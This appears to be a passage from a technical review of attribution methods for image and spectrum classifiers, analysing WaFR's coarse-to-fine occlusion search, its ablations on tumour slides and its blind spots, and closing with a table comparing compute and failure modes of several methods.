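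The coarse-to-fine search accounts for only part of WaFR's success. On ten tumour slides with the first classifier, removing the search lowered the AUROC by 0.009, but the highest-ranked patch was in tumour 60% of the time instead of 100%. Removing the random combinations lowered the AUROC by 0.041. The search therefore mainly finds the strongest evidence, and the random combinations help to rank the rest.

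The rule for splitting squares greatly affects how many runs a method needs. HiPe, an earlier coarse-to-fine method, splits a region when its score is above the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores at that level. It needed a median of 54,726 runs on the 16 slides it completed within a limit of 870,000 runs. On the eight of these slides that contained tumours, its AUROC was 0.924, compared with 0.961 for WaFR.

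Users with access to the network's internals may not need a search. In the ten-slide test, the attention weights the classifier uses to combine the patches reached an AUROC of 0.995 after one run.

### What a coarse first pass can miss

A coarse search can find a small feature, because hiding a large square also hides everything inside it. The search misses the feature when the feature's effect is weak compared with the strongest effect elsewhere, or when something else in the same square offsets it.

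Suppose hiding four squares changes the output by 8, 1.5, 0 and 0. The threshold is a quarter of 8, or 2, so WaFR splits only the first square. The feature worth 1.5 stays in a coarse square, although it might have been the main finding in another picture. One of the squares that scored 0 may contain two features worth +6 and −6. A stack of windows would find both at a smaller size, but WaFR doesn't split that square. On slides, WaFR splits only squares with a positive change, so it would also skip a square containing +5 and −6.

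A method can miss a feature when the picture contains other evidence for the same output, even if the square covers only that feature. In a demonstration with a model that needed only one of several identical targets, WaFR found one of two targets in one picture and one of four in another. In a larger test with trained networks and two or four targets per picture, WaFR, occlusion and two other methods found between 29% and 70% of the targets. The random combinations can help because they sometimes cover several copies at once. However, they use squares a sixteenth as wide as the picture, so they locate small targets poorly.

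Lowering the threshold would catch more weak features but wouldn't help with features that cancel exactly. On artificial pictures 2,048 pixels wide, reducing the threshold from 25% to 10% of the largest change raised the average number of runs from 220 to 278 without improving the deletion score. Starting with smaller squares would separate more cancelling features. The search could use inverse occlusion for redundant features.

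With a similar search, IMO could need far fewer runs, because its adjacent blocks already fit inside one another. Starting with eight blocks of up to 1,024 values and splitting three at each level would take 8 + 4 × 3 × 5 = 68 runs per baseline, instead of about 10,400. But in outlier 4, WaFR's rule would never reach the double peak if the blocks covering the calibration fault scored more than four times as high as the block containing the Hα line. A fixed threshold taken from ordinary spectra would be safer, since a strong fault in one place would not raise the threshold everywhere else.

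WaFR also combines its results into one map that favours small regions, so the reader can't see which scales mattered. The search already records a score for every square it tests, so showing those scores by size would give a partial scale stack without testing any more squares.

### How the methods compare

The run counts below come from different inputs, so they give only a rough ranking of the methods by compute. A run that computes gradients also takes longer than one that computes only the output.

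| Method | Access needed | Model runs | Reports scale? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO | Outputs, plus typical baselines | At least 10,399 per baseline for a spectrum | Yes, one map per window size | Wide windows put more of the outlier into the baseline |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | Gradients | One per blur level | Yes, as blur width | Coarse evidence can take the credit for redundant fine detail |
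| WCAM | Outputs | 6,288 per image | Yes, by wavelet scale | No sign, and no clear gain in locating features |
| WAM | Gradients | One, or more with averaging | Yes, by wavelet scale | Plain gradients can miss redundant evidence |
| MorphoSHAP | Outputs | Up to 1,024 per image | Yes, as the area of each shape | Misses textures and can drop nested shapes |
| WaFR | Outputs | Median of 176 per slide | No, although the search records it | Never refines squares whose effects are weak, redundant or cancelling |
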